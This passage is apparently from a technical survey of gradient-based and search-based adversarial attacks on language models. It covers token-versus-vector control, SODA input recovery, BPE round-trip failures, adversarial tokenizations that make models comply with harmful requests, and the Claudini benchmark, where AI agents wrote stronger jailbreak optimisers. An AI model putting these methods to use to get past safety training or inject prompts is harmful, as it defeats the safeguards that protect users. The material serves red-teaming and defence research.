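These tests show only that the nearest token fails. A token further away might have the same effect through a different mechanism. With only one position to fill, running the model on every token in the vocabulary would show whether any token works.

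### Control per vector and per token

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much more an attacker can do with free vectors than with tokens. He chose random target continuations and optimised changes to the embeddings of the first a tokens in the context, with no limit on their size. He then found the target length t at which half of the attacks succeeded. It grew in proportion to the number of vectors:

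t = κa

κ is the number of output tokens that the attacker controls per vector. On Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, κ was about 24. On a version with 1.4 billion parameters it was over 100.

To attack Pythia-70M with tokens, Fort went through the attack positions from left to right, tried the entire vocabulary at each, and kept the best token. The attacker needed about eight input tokens to control one output token, so κ was only 0.12. One free vector gave as much control as about 200 tokens.

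Fort explains the difference by counting bits. An embedding in this model has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, while choosing one of about 50,000 tokens takes fewer than 16. If control were proportional to bits, κ for tokens would be 0.002 times κ for vectors. The measured ratio was 0.005, which is fairly close for such a simple theory, though it means tokens gave somewhat more control per bit.

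But the measured value for tokens also reflects a weak search, because Fort's method makes a single pass and never revisits a choice. GCG's exact-string results on Llama 2 correspond to about 0.8 output tokens per input token, though those strings were ordinary language, which is easier to produce than random tokens.

Better search can close only part of the gap between token attacks and free-vector attacks. If the model always picks its most probable next token, each input has one continuation. With a vocabulary of V tokens, an attack of a tokens can reach at most V^a of the V^t possible targets of t tokens. If the target is random and one token longer than the attack, the chance that any attack can reach it is at most one in 50,000. So however good the search is, one input token can control at most about one random output token, while one free vector controlled 24. The relaxation accounts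 for at least that difference. Blends on the simplex should fall in between, because they cannot leave the convex hull of the token embeddings.

### SODA: looking for a known answer

The input-recovery test of Skapars and colleagues has a known solution, like the brute-force test of Carlini and colleagues. The loss in this test measures the distance between the next-token probabilities that a candidate produces and those that the hidden input produced. It is zero at the hidden input and never negative, so no blend can achieve a lower loss than the hidden input. The relaxation gap is therefore zero, and every failure must come from the search.

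Their algorithm, SODA, gives each token a score z and feeds the model the blend softmax(z/0.05). The low temperature keeps the blends fairly sharp. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores.
2. Update the scores with Adam, which divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size.
3. Multiply all the scores by 0.9.
4. Round to the highest-scoring tokens, and stop if their loss is zero.

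Because of step 3, only a tenth of any update remains after 22 steps, so an early mistake does not permanently commit the search to the wrong token. SODA also clears Adam's running averages every 50 steps and restarts from new random scores every 1,500 steps.

Adam normally corrects its averages for having started at zero. SODA leaves out this correction, which makes the steps after each reset larger. If the gradient stays constant, they are two to three times the normal size for nearly all 50 steps. These larger steps help the search escape local minima.

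The researchers removed these features to see which ones mattered. The table shows how often each version recovered the whole input on a 33-million-parameter model, averaged over random inputs of one to ten tokens.

| Version | Exact recoveries |
|---|---|
| Full SODA | 79.5% |
| With Adam's usual correction | 45.5% |
| Without resets | 44.2% |
| Without shrinking the scores | 20.0% |
| Softmax blends with none of these features | 23.4% |
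| Gradient descent on free vectors | 24.6% |

Searching over blends on the simplex did slightly worse than searching over free vectors until Skapars and colleagues added the other features. Restoring Adam's bias correction hurt performance about as much as removing the resets, presumably because the larger steps depend on both omitting the correction and keeping the resets.

With similar limits on running time, PEZ recovered 14.1% of the inputs, GCG 11.8% and ARCA 10.1%. GCG put more individual tokens in the right place, 29.1% compared with 17.7% for PEZ. It often found part of the input and then got stuck, perhaps because it changes one token at a time and the remaining tokens had to change together.

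The next table breaks down SODA's exact recoveries by input length:

| Model | Vocabulary | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 9 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 33 million parameters | 50,257 | 100% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-2, 85 million | 50,257 | 99.3% | 93.7% | 29.4% | 1.3% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 50,257 | 99.7% | 92.2% | 32.9% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion | 151,936 | 93.2% | 67.4% | 11.1% | 0.4% |
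| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 151,936 | 93.8% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0% |

The two GPT-2 models gave similar results, although one is nearly 18 times as large as the other. Text was harder to recover from the smaller Qwen model than from the larger GPT-2. Vocabulary size seems to matter more than the number of parameters. Natural text was easier to recover than random tokens. On the 33-million-parameter model, SODA recovered 95.7% of excerpts from children's stories and 87.6% of excerpts from Reddit comments.

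SODA's large lead depends on having the output probabilities. When the researchers supplied only 25 tokens of output text, SODA recovered 3.6% of the random inputs and GCG 1.7%. Many inputs can produce the same text, so a search may find one that does but isn't the original. A jailbreak can use any input that produces the target text, so exact recovery is a much stricter test.

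## Token sequences that do not survive a round trip

GCG, PGD and SODA all return a sequence of token numbers. An attacker with a copy of the model can feed these numbers directly into it, but someone using a chatbot through a website can only type text. The website's tokenizer then turns the text into tokens, which may differ from the ones the search found. Decoding a token sequence to text and encoding the text again is called a round trip, and it changes many sequences.

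### How byte-pair encoding splits a text

Most current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE builds a vocabulary starting from single characters or bytes. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text, adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is large enough. Each addition also creates a merge rule, and earlier rules have priority over later ones.

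To encode a text, the tokenizer splits it into characters, then repeatedly applies the highest-priority merge rule that matches until no rule does. The same text always gives the same tokens, which are its canonical tokenization. Any other token sequence that decodes to the same text is non-canonical. With the vocabulary {a, b, ab}, both [a][b] and [ab] decode to "ab", but encoding "ab" gives [ab].

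A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps, and each gap may or may not be a token boundary, so there are up to 2^(n−1) ways to split the string into tokens. The number is lower if some of the pieces are not in the vocabulary. With the vocabulary {a, b, ab}, only four of the eight ways to split "abab" work. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts 52 tokenizations of the word "Tokens" in Llama 2's vocabulary and more than 10^267 of the paper's own abstract. Six letters allow only 32 splits, so the count of 52 presumably includes the space that Llama 2's tokenizer adds before a text, which raises the maximum to 64.

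### What re-encoding does to an attack

Suppose an attacker searches over pairs of tokens from {a, b, ab} and finds these values of J:

| Tokens found | J | Text | Tokens after re-encoding | J after re-encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [a][b] | 5 | ab | [ab] | 1 |
| [b][a] | 3 | ba | [b][a] | 3 |

The search returns [a][b], but typing "ab" gives a J of 1, which is lower than the J for "ba". Re-encoding turns "ab" into one token instead of two, so the model looks up a different embedding and every later token moves one position earlier. This could also raise J by chance, but a fall is more likely because the search picked [a][b] for its unusually high J.

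Tokens that spell ordinary words can also change when decoded and re-encoded. Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, give the example of "no" followed by "body", which re-encodes as the single token "nobody". *ReTokSync* (2026) gives the example of "any" and "thing" becoming "anything". The first adversarial token can also merge with the end of the user's request, which a test of the adversarial tokens alone would miss.

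When a service accepts only text, a search over token IDs is a relaxation, because it covers every sequence that text can produce and many that no text can produce. Finding a successful sequence therefore doesn't prove that a successful text exists. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can enter token IDs directly, so a non-canonical sequence, which no text produces, is still a real attack.

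Surviving the round trip matters less when the attacker plans to use the string on a model with a different tokenizer, because that tokenizer will split the text in its own way.

Text can also change when the round trip starts from text. BPE itself always gives back the original, as Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, but many tokenizers alter the text before they split it. The lower-case version of BERT removes capital letters and accents, and it replaces characters that it cannot represent with a single "unknown" token. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, measures how many texts come back unchanged. It also computes an error rate, which is the number of character edits between the original and the result divided by the original's length. If "Élan" comes back as "elan", the error rate is 0.25.

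This kind of failure does little harm to an attacker who searches over text. The model's output already reflects the altered text, so every value of J is correct. The attacker only wastes some queries on changes, such as capitalization, that never reach the model.

### Why later tokens cannot repair a bad start

Adding more tokens after [a][b] cannot make it canonical. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) proves that BPE, Unigram and WordPiece tokenizers are non-recovering, meaning that adding a token to a non-canonical sequence always gives another non-canonical sequence.

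Under BPE, appending a token t to a non-canonical sequence s cannot make the whole sequence canonical. If s followed by t is canonical, the encoder left a boundary between them. BPE never undoes a merge, so no merge crossed that boundary, and the merges to its left happened exactly as they would have without t. Encoding the text of s alone therefore gives s, so s is canonical too.

Later text can still move an earlier token boundary. Suppose the vocabulary also contains c and bc, and the rule for bc has priority over the rule for ab. Then "ab" encodes as [ab], while "abc" encodes as [a][bc]. Adding c changes how the earlier letters are split, but neither encoding begins with [a][b].

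By the same argument, any stretch of a canonical sequence is canonical, including each pair of neighbouring tokens. Chatzi and colleagues explain that for BPE, when s is canonical, checking the last token of s together with t is enough to tell whether s followed by t is canonical. A BPE sequence is therefore canonical exactly when every neighbouring pair is.

The theorem assumes that every token sequence decodes to a definite string, which is true of bytes but not of incomplete characters, so measurements on real models can seem to contradict it. Yan and Murawaki had three models generate text and noted each token that caused a mismatch when it first appeared. By the end of the text, 9% of these mismatches had disappeared for Llama 2, 82% for Swallow (a Japanese model) and 88% for Qwen2.5. They observe that Swallow and Qwen often generate tokens that hold only part of a character. A Chinese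 or Japanese character usually takes three bytes, and a token may contain just one or two of them. Until the other bytes arrive, the decoder has no valid character to print, so its output encodes to different tokens.

Chatzi and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the theorem still holds for tokenizers that cut text into chunks before merging, but it can fail if the cuts depend on the text that follows. Suppose a tokenizer keeps two spaces together at the end of a text but separates them when a digit follows. Two single-space tokens are then non-canonical on their own, because their text re-encodes as one double-space token, but they become canonical when a digit is added.

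Where the theorem holds, a program that builds text from left to right can reject a token as soon as it breaks canonicity, without losing any canonical sequence. Chatzi and colleagues use this to make a model generate only canonical sequences. They add Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities, as in the sampling method behind Gumbel-softmax, and try tokens from the highest resulting score down until one passes the check. If canonical continuations have 99% of the probability, this takes fewer than 1.02 checks per token on average.

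The same kind of check is useful for hiding messages in text, where one wrong token can garble everything after it. Yan and Murawaki remove every candidate token that fails the check. *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) checks each step while embedding a watermark.

### The filter in GCG

GCG changes tokens in the middle of a sequence, so its implementations usually put each whole candidate through a round trip and discard those whose tokens change. If every candidate in a batch fails, they keep the whole batch so that the search can continue. GCG also allows only tokens made of ASCII characters, as Geisler and colleagues mention. Each ASCII character takes a single byte, so this rules out tokens that hold part of a character.

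The filter takes little computation compared with the forward passes, and it saves a pass for every candidate it discards. But it leaves fewer swaps to choose from. If a fifth of the candidates fail, a batch of 512 shrinks to about 410.

The filter can also block the route to a good text. Suppose the vocabulary contains a, b, c, d, e, ad and cb, and the search has to get from [a][b] to [c][d], both of which are canonical. Changing the first token gives [c][b], which re-encodes as [cb], and changing the second gives [a][d], which re-encodes as [ad], so the filter discards both results. The search can still go through [e][b] and [e][d], but that takes three swaps instead of two, and J may be low for those intermediate sequences.

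If every candidate fails the check and the filter keeps the whole batch, the search moves to a non-canonical string. The bad pair stays there until a swap changes one of its two tokens. With 20 positions and one bad pair, swaps at the other 18 positions all fail the next check, so only about 51 of the next 512 candidates can pass. If any of them pass, the filter discards all the candidates that fail, and the search has to accept a repair even if it lowers J. A search that starts from a non-canonical string has the same problem from the first step.

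Since BPE depends only on neighbouring pairs, a program could check a swap by testing the new token with each of its neighbours, without re-encoding the whole text. This works as long as the current text is canonical and the tokenizer has no unusual rules for splitting text into chunks.

### Relaxed searches have to wait until rounding

A blend of 60% "no" and 40% "any" does not correspond to any text, so it cannot be decoded and encoded again. PGD and the other relaxed searches can check a round trip only after the gradient step, once they have turned the blend into tokens by rounding or sampling. GCG can discard a candidate that fails and use another from the same batch, but PGD has only one rounded text per step.

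The search can still use that text by re-encoding it and computing J for the new tokens. As long as the tokenizer doesn't alter the text itself, the new tokens will survive further round trips, so typing the text gives the same J. The search can save the text if that J is the best so far. However, the re-encoded sequence may be shorter than the table of weights, and the gradient still doesn't indicate which blends will round badly.

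In principle, a search with BPE could add a penalty for bad pairs. Let C(u, v) be 1 if token u followed by token v fails the round trip and 0 otherwise. The penalty would be

Σᵢ Σ_u Σ_v wᵢ(u) · wᵢ₊₁(v) · C(u, v)

where wᵢ(u) is the weight of token u at position i. For one-hot vectors, this counts the bad pairs, so it is zero exactly when the sequence is canonical. A full table of C for 32,000 tokens has about a billion entries, but if a blend has only ten tokens per position, the program needs just 100 of them for each pair of neighbouring positions. The penalty would only discourage bad pairs, though, and the search would still have to check its rounded text.

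### How often sequences fail

Text that a model generates normally mostly survives a round trip. Jovanović and colleagues generated 1,000 completions with Llama 3.1 8B and re-encoded them, and on average 99.5% of positions kept the same token.

That figure is a poor measure of how many whole sequences survive. If two tokens merge halfway through a text, every later token moves by one place, and about half the positions no longer match. An average of 99.5% could mean that 1% of the texts failed halfway through, or that many more failed near the end.

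Yan and Murawaki counted whole texts. They generated 1,000 samples for each model and length, and the table shows the share in which at least one token changed:

| Tokens generated | Llama 2, English | Swallow, Japanese | Qwen2.5, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 17.7% | 9.6% | 18.1% |
| 400 | 53.0% | 34.2% | 66.4% |

Fewer than 0.6% of individual tokens were affected in any of these tests, but one affected token is enough to change the sequence. Some of Llama 2's failures came from the start-of-text and end-of-text markers it generated, which an attacker's string would not normally contain.

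Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for strings from an adversarial search, but it is probably higher. Models learn from canonical text, so they tend to give low probability to tokens that would merge with the one before. Among the 64 most probable next tokens for Llama 2, Yan and Murawaki found that 1.5% would cause a mismatch, but these tokens held only 0.18% of the probability. An optimiser that scores candidates only by J does not penalise such tokens.

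A small failure rate per pair adds up even in a short string. A 20-token string has 19 neighbouring pairs. If each pair survives with probability q, independently of the others, the whole string survives with probability q^19. That is 83% for q = 0.99, 38% for q = 0.95 and 14% for q = 0.9. Without a filter, a search could easily return a string whose tokens change when it is decoded to text and tokenized again.

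### Re-encoding inside deployed services

Commercial models generate non-canonical sequences too. Chatzi and colleagues sent the same prompts to several services 100 times each and looked for pairs of replies with identical text but different token counts. In German, they found such pairs for every model they tried except Gemini. Because customers pay per token, two people can be charged prices up to 15% apart for the same text. In one example from an open-weight Qwen model, the same German sentence took 26 tokens in one reply and 28 in another.

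The effect also extends beyond single words. The researchers examined longer translations into German by one of OpenAI's models. In 88% of the cases where a word first appeared as non-canonical tokens, all the later occurrences they examined used the same tokens.

If a service stores a conversation as text, it has to re-encode the model's earlier replies at the next turn, and the model may receive different tokens from the ones it generated. Re-encoding can also happen within a single reply. *SGLang* (2023) describes serving software that can force a model's output into a fixed format. When the format leaves only one possible continuation, the software inserts that text and re-encodes it along with all the previous text, so that the tokens match the encoding the model saw in training. An attack that relies on a non-canonical sequence may therefore stop working partway through a conversation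 or reply, even if the attacker got the sequence into the model.

### Searching over the tokenizations of one text

An attacker who can supply token IDs can also keep the text fixed and search over its tokenizations. This preserves the meaning, because every allowed input spells the same words. Similarly, the attack on DNA classifiers swapped codons without changing the protein.

The search is still hard in general. Geh and colleagues proved in 2024 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any tokenization of a given string has a probability above a given threshold. They reduce 3-SAT to this problem by representing each true-or-false variable as a choice between ways to split a piece of the string. Computing the total probability of all the string's tokenizations is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

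The difficulty is that a language model's probability for each token can depend on all the tokens before it. If it depended only on the previous token, a program could work through the string from left to right and keep only the best partial tokenization ending in each token. But because earlier tokens also matter, two partial tokenizations that end in the same token can lead to different probabilities later, so the program cannot safely drop either.

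*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) considers another version of the problem, in which a dishonest provider wants to bill for as many tokens as possible. Finding the longest tokenization whose probability stays above a threshold is also NP-hard.

The canonical tokenization is usually the most probable one, at least for short texts. Geh and colleagues checked this with a search that abandons any partial tokenization once its probability falls below that of the canonical one. This is safe because adding tokens never raises the probability. The search found no more probable tokenization of their test sentence, but its running time grew exponentially and they stopped it after an hour. Rare words can be exceptions. For "Hypnopaturist", one model gave 99.5% of the probability to [Hyp][no][patu][rist] and only 0.04% to the canonical [Hyp][nop][atu][rist].

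An attacker, by contrast, wants the tokenization that makes a target reply most probable, regardless of how probable the tokenization itself is. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) take the earlier hardness result as a sign that exact search is infeasible here too, and use a greedy search instead.

They measure the distance from one tokenization to another by counting the tokens that have to be inserted, while deletions are free. Going from [token][ization] to [token][iza][tion] inserts two tokens, so the distance is 2. The search runs as follows:

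1. List the neighbours of the current tokenization, which are those at distance 2.
2. Run the model on each one and compute the probability of the target reply.
3. Move to the neighbour with the highest probability and repeat.

If tokens have a maximum length, the number of neighbours of a tokenization grows at most quadratically with its number of tokens, so the search does not need a gradient to shortlist candidates.

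Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck also state that steps between neighbours can connect any two BPE tokenizations of a string. This holds if neighbours may be at distance 1 or 2, but not if the distance must be exactly 2, because going from [a][b] to [ab] inserts only one token. When both distances are allowed, the search can split any tokenization into single characters and then merge them into any other, because every longer BPE token came from merging two shorter ones.

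The attack is useful only if the model still understands the altered input. In one test, three models answered 15 multiple-choice questions, with 128 tokenizations sampled at each distance from the canonical one. Accuracy fell gradually as the distance grew, so tokenizations close to the canonical one kept most of the meaning. Fifteen questions is a very small test, but the same trend appeared in all three models.

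The greedy search left the text unchanged but made all three models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The researchers suggest that safety training mainly affects how a model responds to canonical tokenizations, because the training data contains only those.

A service that accepts only text and encodes it itself blocks this attack completely, because each text then has only one tokenization. This doesn't stop attacks that use token sequences that are already canonical, or attackers who run the model themselves. Developers of open-weight models could instead include non-canonical tokenizations in training. BPE dropout does this by randomly skipping merge rules, although it was designed to make models robust to noisy text. It would cover only a tiny sample of the possible tokenizations.

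## Swaps, relaxations and gradient-free search at equal compute, 2026

Hu and colleagues measured GCG's success rate against Vicuna at 99.4%, while Biswas and colleagues measured it at 25.5%. The two groups used different requests and different tests of success, so neither figure is much use for comparing GCG with a method from another paper. Most claims that one search method beats another come from experiments like these.

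Comparisons rarely gave each method equal compute. Zou and colleagues gave PEZ and GBDA far less than GCG, while Geisler and colleagues matched methods by time and Biswas and colleagues matched them by number of steps. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with.

Results also depend on the target. On Llama 2, ADC beat GCG on harmful requests but not on exact strings. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) reported 100% success against many models with gradient-free random search, but a handwritten template contributed to that success, and the search only had to make one opening token more likely.

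### Ten random tokens

*Claudini*, which appeared in March 2026 and has since been revised, compares 33 published methods on the same task with the same compute budget. Each method searches freely for 15 tokens that will make a model produce 10 random tokens from its vocabulary. The score is the token-forcing loss on targets not used during development, averaged over five models. The task involves no request for the model to answer and no judge.

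The budget is 10^17 arithmetic operations per attack. A forward pass counts as 2 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens) operations, and a backward pass as twice that. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 25 tokens, ignoring any chat markers, a forward pass takes 3.5 × 10^11 operations, so the budget allows about 286,000 forward passes. GCG with its default batch could take about 555 steps, and ADC with its default 16 parallel searches could take about 4,500. Both are close to the run lengths their developers chose, so the budget doesn't obviously favour either method.

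The count is only roughly equal, because it leaves out the embedding table, which a relaxation has to multiply by its weights at every step. This extra work is about 1% of a forward pass on Llama 2, but a larger share on Gemma, whose vocabulary is eight times as large. A fixed number of operations also allows 3.5 times as many passes on a 2-billion-parameter model as on a 7-billion one. This may be partly why every method in the table below did best, or tied for its best, on the smallest model.

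The paper's main formula sums the loss over the ten target tokens, while its description of the algorithms averages it. The reported values fit the average. A model that spread its probability evenly over V tokens would have a loss of ln V per token, which is 10.4 for Llama 2 and 12.5 for Gemma. Summed over ten tokens, that would exceed 100, whereas the worst method in the comparison averaged 17.77.

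A loss can exceed ln V because models don't assign equal probability to every token. If Qwen gives 99% of its probability to a few plausible tokens and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over its whole vocabulary, a random target token has a loss of about 16.5.

As in Carlini and colleagues' brute-force test, the researchers know a solution exists. Fifteen tokens are enough to hold the ten target tokens and a short instruction to repeat them. If the model repeats them, the loss is close to zero, so any remaining loss measures how far the search fell short.

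### Equal averages, unequal models

The table gives the average loss per target token. I-GCG is a 2024 variant of GCG, and LSGM, from the same work, is a change to the gradient.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG with LSGM | 4.05 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| I-GCG | 4.04 | 3.69 | 4.89 | 2.05 | 2.44 | 3.43 |
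| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| PGD | 7.12 | 3.54 | 6.04 | 1.88 | 3.64 | 4.44 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Even guessing | 11.9 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 11.8 | 11.8 |

GCG swaps tokens, while PGD and ADC optimise blends of tokens, but their average losses are practically the same. None of them comes close to solving the task. A loss of 4.43 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1.2% for each target token, given the ones before it.

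ADC's loss varies widely between models. It was 0.27 on Gemma 2 (a probability of 76% per token) and 8.62 on Qwen (about one in 5,500). Vocabulary size doesn't explain this, because Gemma 2 has the largest vocabulary of the five models and Llama 2, where ADC also did badly, has the smallest. ADC's schedule might explain some of the variation, because it forces the blends of tokens to become sparser, and so easier to round well, only as the model's predictions improve. A search that makes no early progress can therefore keep dense blends that round badly.

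LSGM deliberately distorts the gradient. Each block of a transformer adds its output to its input, so the derivative of one block is 1 + f′, where the 1 comes from the direct path and f′ from the computation inside the block. LSGM multiplies the second part by a number γ below 1:

1 + f′ becomes 1 + γf′

A contribution that passes through j of these inner computations is multiplied by γ^j, so with γ = 0.85 and j = 10, about 20% of it is left. The result is no longer the true gradient of J, but using it lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.23. The predicted gradients of Ciosek and colleagues had also sometimes done better than exact ones.

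The random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues averaged 12.33, slightly worse than random guessing, while GCG averaged 4.43. Random search uses one forward pass per candidate, and GCG spends less than 1% of its computation on gradients, so the two could test nearly the same number of candidates. The gap therefore comes mostly from which candidates they tested and how they moved between them. This is the best evidence so far that the token gradient is worth computing, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

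Relaxations appear at both ends of the ranking. GBDA and PEZ each averaged more than 10. They had the same compute budget as GCG this time, so too little compute was probably not the only reason they failed against chatbots in 2023. The worst method, COLD-Attack, was also a relaxation.

### Tuning one model at a time

The researchers also tuned 25 of the methods with Optuna, a program that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. Each method got 100 trials, all on Qwen. The table compares the loss on Qwen with the average loss on the other four models.

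| Method | Qwen, default | Qwen, tuned | Other four, default | Other four, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 5.32 | 3.63 | 2.75 |
| I-GCG | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.27 | 2.58 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 5.24 | 3.43 | 6.23 |

Tuning lowered GCG's average over all five models from 4.43 to 3.26. This improvement is nearly as large as the one from LSGM and puts plain GCG ahead of I-GCG with default settings. A paper that beats GCG's default settings by a similar margin may have found better settings rather than a better algorithm. TAO's rule for choosing swaps by direction, for example, averaged 3.46 after tuning, slightly worse than tuned GCG.

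Tuning ADC on Qwen worsened its results on every other model. Its loss on Llama 2 rose from 6.63 to 10.89, about the level of guessing tokens uniformly at random. Someone who tuned and tested ADC only on Qwen would have concluded that it was as good as tuned GCG (5.24 against 5.32), but would have decided that relaxations don't work after trying the same settings on Llama 2. GCG seems much less sensitive to its settings, presumably because it tests real token swaps before accepting one, so a bad setting wastes computation but doesn't misdirect the search.

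### Optimisers written by AI agents

*Claudini* mainly tested whether an AI agent could write better search algorithms than people had. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, the code and results of the earlier methods. The agent repeatedly wrote a new variant, ran it and read the results. It ran 100 experiments: 19 on Qwen, 44 on Llama 2 and 37 on Gemma 7B.

Its best method, which combines ADC with LSGM, averaged 1.85, compared with 2.51 for I-GCG, the best of the older methods after tuning. The lowest average in the benchmark therefore came from a relaxation.

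Apart from LSGM, the main change was to run 6 searches in parallel instead of 16. Each search still takes steps of the same size, even though the learning rate is 10 instead of ADC's default of 160, because ADC averages the loss over its 16 searches and the agent's version sums it. With the same compute budget, each search can take about 2.7 times as many steps, roughly 12,000 instead of 4,500. In this benchmark, ADC's default seems to run too many searches with too few steps each.

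On Llama 2, the agent's method had a loss of 4.49, worse than GCG's 4.15 with default settings and 3.05 after tuning. The 0.34 gap to default GCG is small relative to the standard deviation of GCG's results on that model, which was 1.3. The gap to tuned GCG is harder to dismiss, especially as the agent had spent 44 experiments on Llama 2. Swaps therefore still look like the better choice on that model, as they did when Hu and colleagues asked it for exact strings. On the other four models, the agent's method had an average loss of about 1.2, compared with 4.5 for GCG.

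The comparison with Optuna isn't quite fair, because the agent could develop its methods on three models and Optuna could use only one. But the extra models can't fully explain the agent's advantage. By its sixth experiment, when it had worked only on Qwen, the agent had already beaten the best result that Optuna would reach on the training targets in 100 trials per method. Optuna can adjust only the numbers in an algorithm, while the agent could also combine parts of different algorithms.

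Most of the agent's progress came from such combinations and from tuning, and the researchers say they saw no fundamentally new algorithm. With only GCG and internet access, Opus 4.6 reached a best training loss of 2.12 on Qwen, compared with 0.12 with the full library. A second agent, built on Kimi K2.6, arrived at the same combination of ADC and LSGM. This is less surprising because both agents could read the same library, in which GCG with LSGM was the strongest method.

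One of the relaxations the agent tried, a variant with straight-through gradients, did not work. A single failed attempt by an agent is weak evidence against straight-through gradients in general, but it is consistent with PEZ's poor result.

Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, lists *Claudini* in its catalogue of attacks and notes that independent reproduction "is not documented". The ranking of the older methods is easier to trust than the size of the agents' lead, because none of the 33 was a new method by the researchers themselves.

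### The answer in the starting input

Another agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, bypassed the search by putting the target tokens into the starting input, so the model only had to repeat them.

This is a valid solution because the rules allow any 15 tokens, but it weakens one reason for using random targets. The researchers wanted targets without any pattern or meaning, so that a method could succeed only by optimising the loss well. Copying works even when the target has no pattern, so a method can now do well either by optimising well or by exploiting language models' ability to repeat text, and the loss alone doesn't show which.

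The shortcut also makes the other results look weak. A person who could type into the model would probably try "repeat after me" within a minute, yet most of the 33 optimisers, with hundreds of thousands of forward passes each, came nowhere near so low a loss. This is probably because tokens interact. An instruction to repeat has little effect on the target's probability unless the prompt also contains the target tokens, and those tokens may help only a little without an instruction to copy them. A search that judges one swap at a time can miss such a pair, as in the z₁z₂ example. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls gradient attacks on prompts unreliable because the input space is vast and discrete, and generally recommends methods that work directly with text.

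The argument from copying may overstate how close to zero the loss can get on some models. Real tokens can nearly solve the task on Qwen, where the agent reached a training loss of 0.12, and on Gemma 2, where ADC reached 0.27. On Llama 2, even tuned GCG stopped at 3.05. A short instruction to repeat random tokens may work less well on that model, in which case some of the remaining loss is not due to the search.

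### Methods built for other goals

The researchers warn that a low rank here does not mean a method is weak. They removed everything specific to jailbreaks, leaving only the optimiser. The random search ran without its handwritten template, prepared starting text and judge, and it had to force all ten tokens instead of one. Its fall from 100% success to a loss worse than guessing is therefore hardly surprising.

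The version of GCG with REINFORCE did even worse, with an average loss of 15.97, compared with 4.43 for GCG alone. The benchmark replaced its score for harmful replies with the share of positions at which a sampled reply matches the target. Replies almost never match random target tokens by chance, so the score presumably stayed near zero and gave the search almost no guidance.

Random targets also leave out what makes some attacks easy. A compliant opening is ordinary language that the model already knows how to write, so the attacker only has to overcome the model's training to refuse. Because the model would hardly ever write ten random tokens, the benchmark measures optimisers better than it measures how vulnerable any chatbot is.

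Some evidence suggests that the ranking carries over to a new model and task. The researchers tested the methods on prompt injections against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, with a harmless word as the target and ten times the budget. The agent's combination of ADC and LSGM succeeded on all 50 test instructions, although the agent had never worked on this model or task. The best older method, after tuning, succeeded on 82% of them.

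But the researchers fed token numbers directly into the model and did not require the sequences to stay the same when decoded to text and re-encoded, so the 100% applies to an attacker who can supply token numbers. The random-target task has the same limitation, because the 15 tokens that a method finds may change when re-encoded, even though the targets do not.
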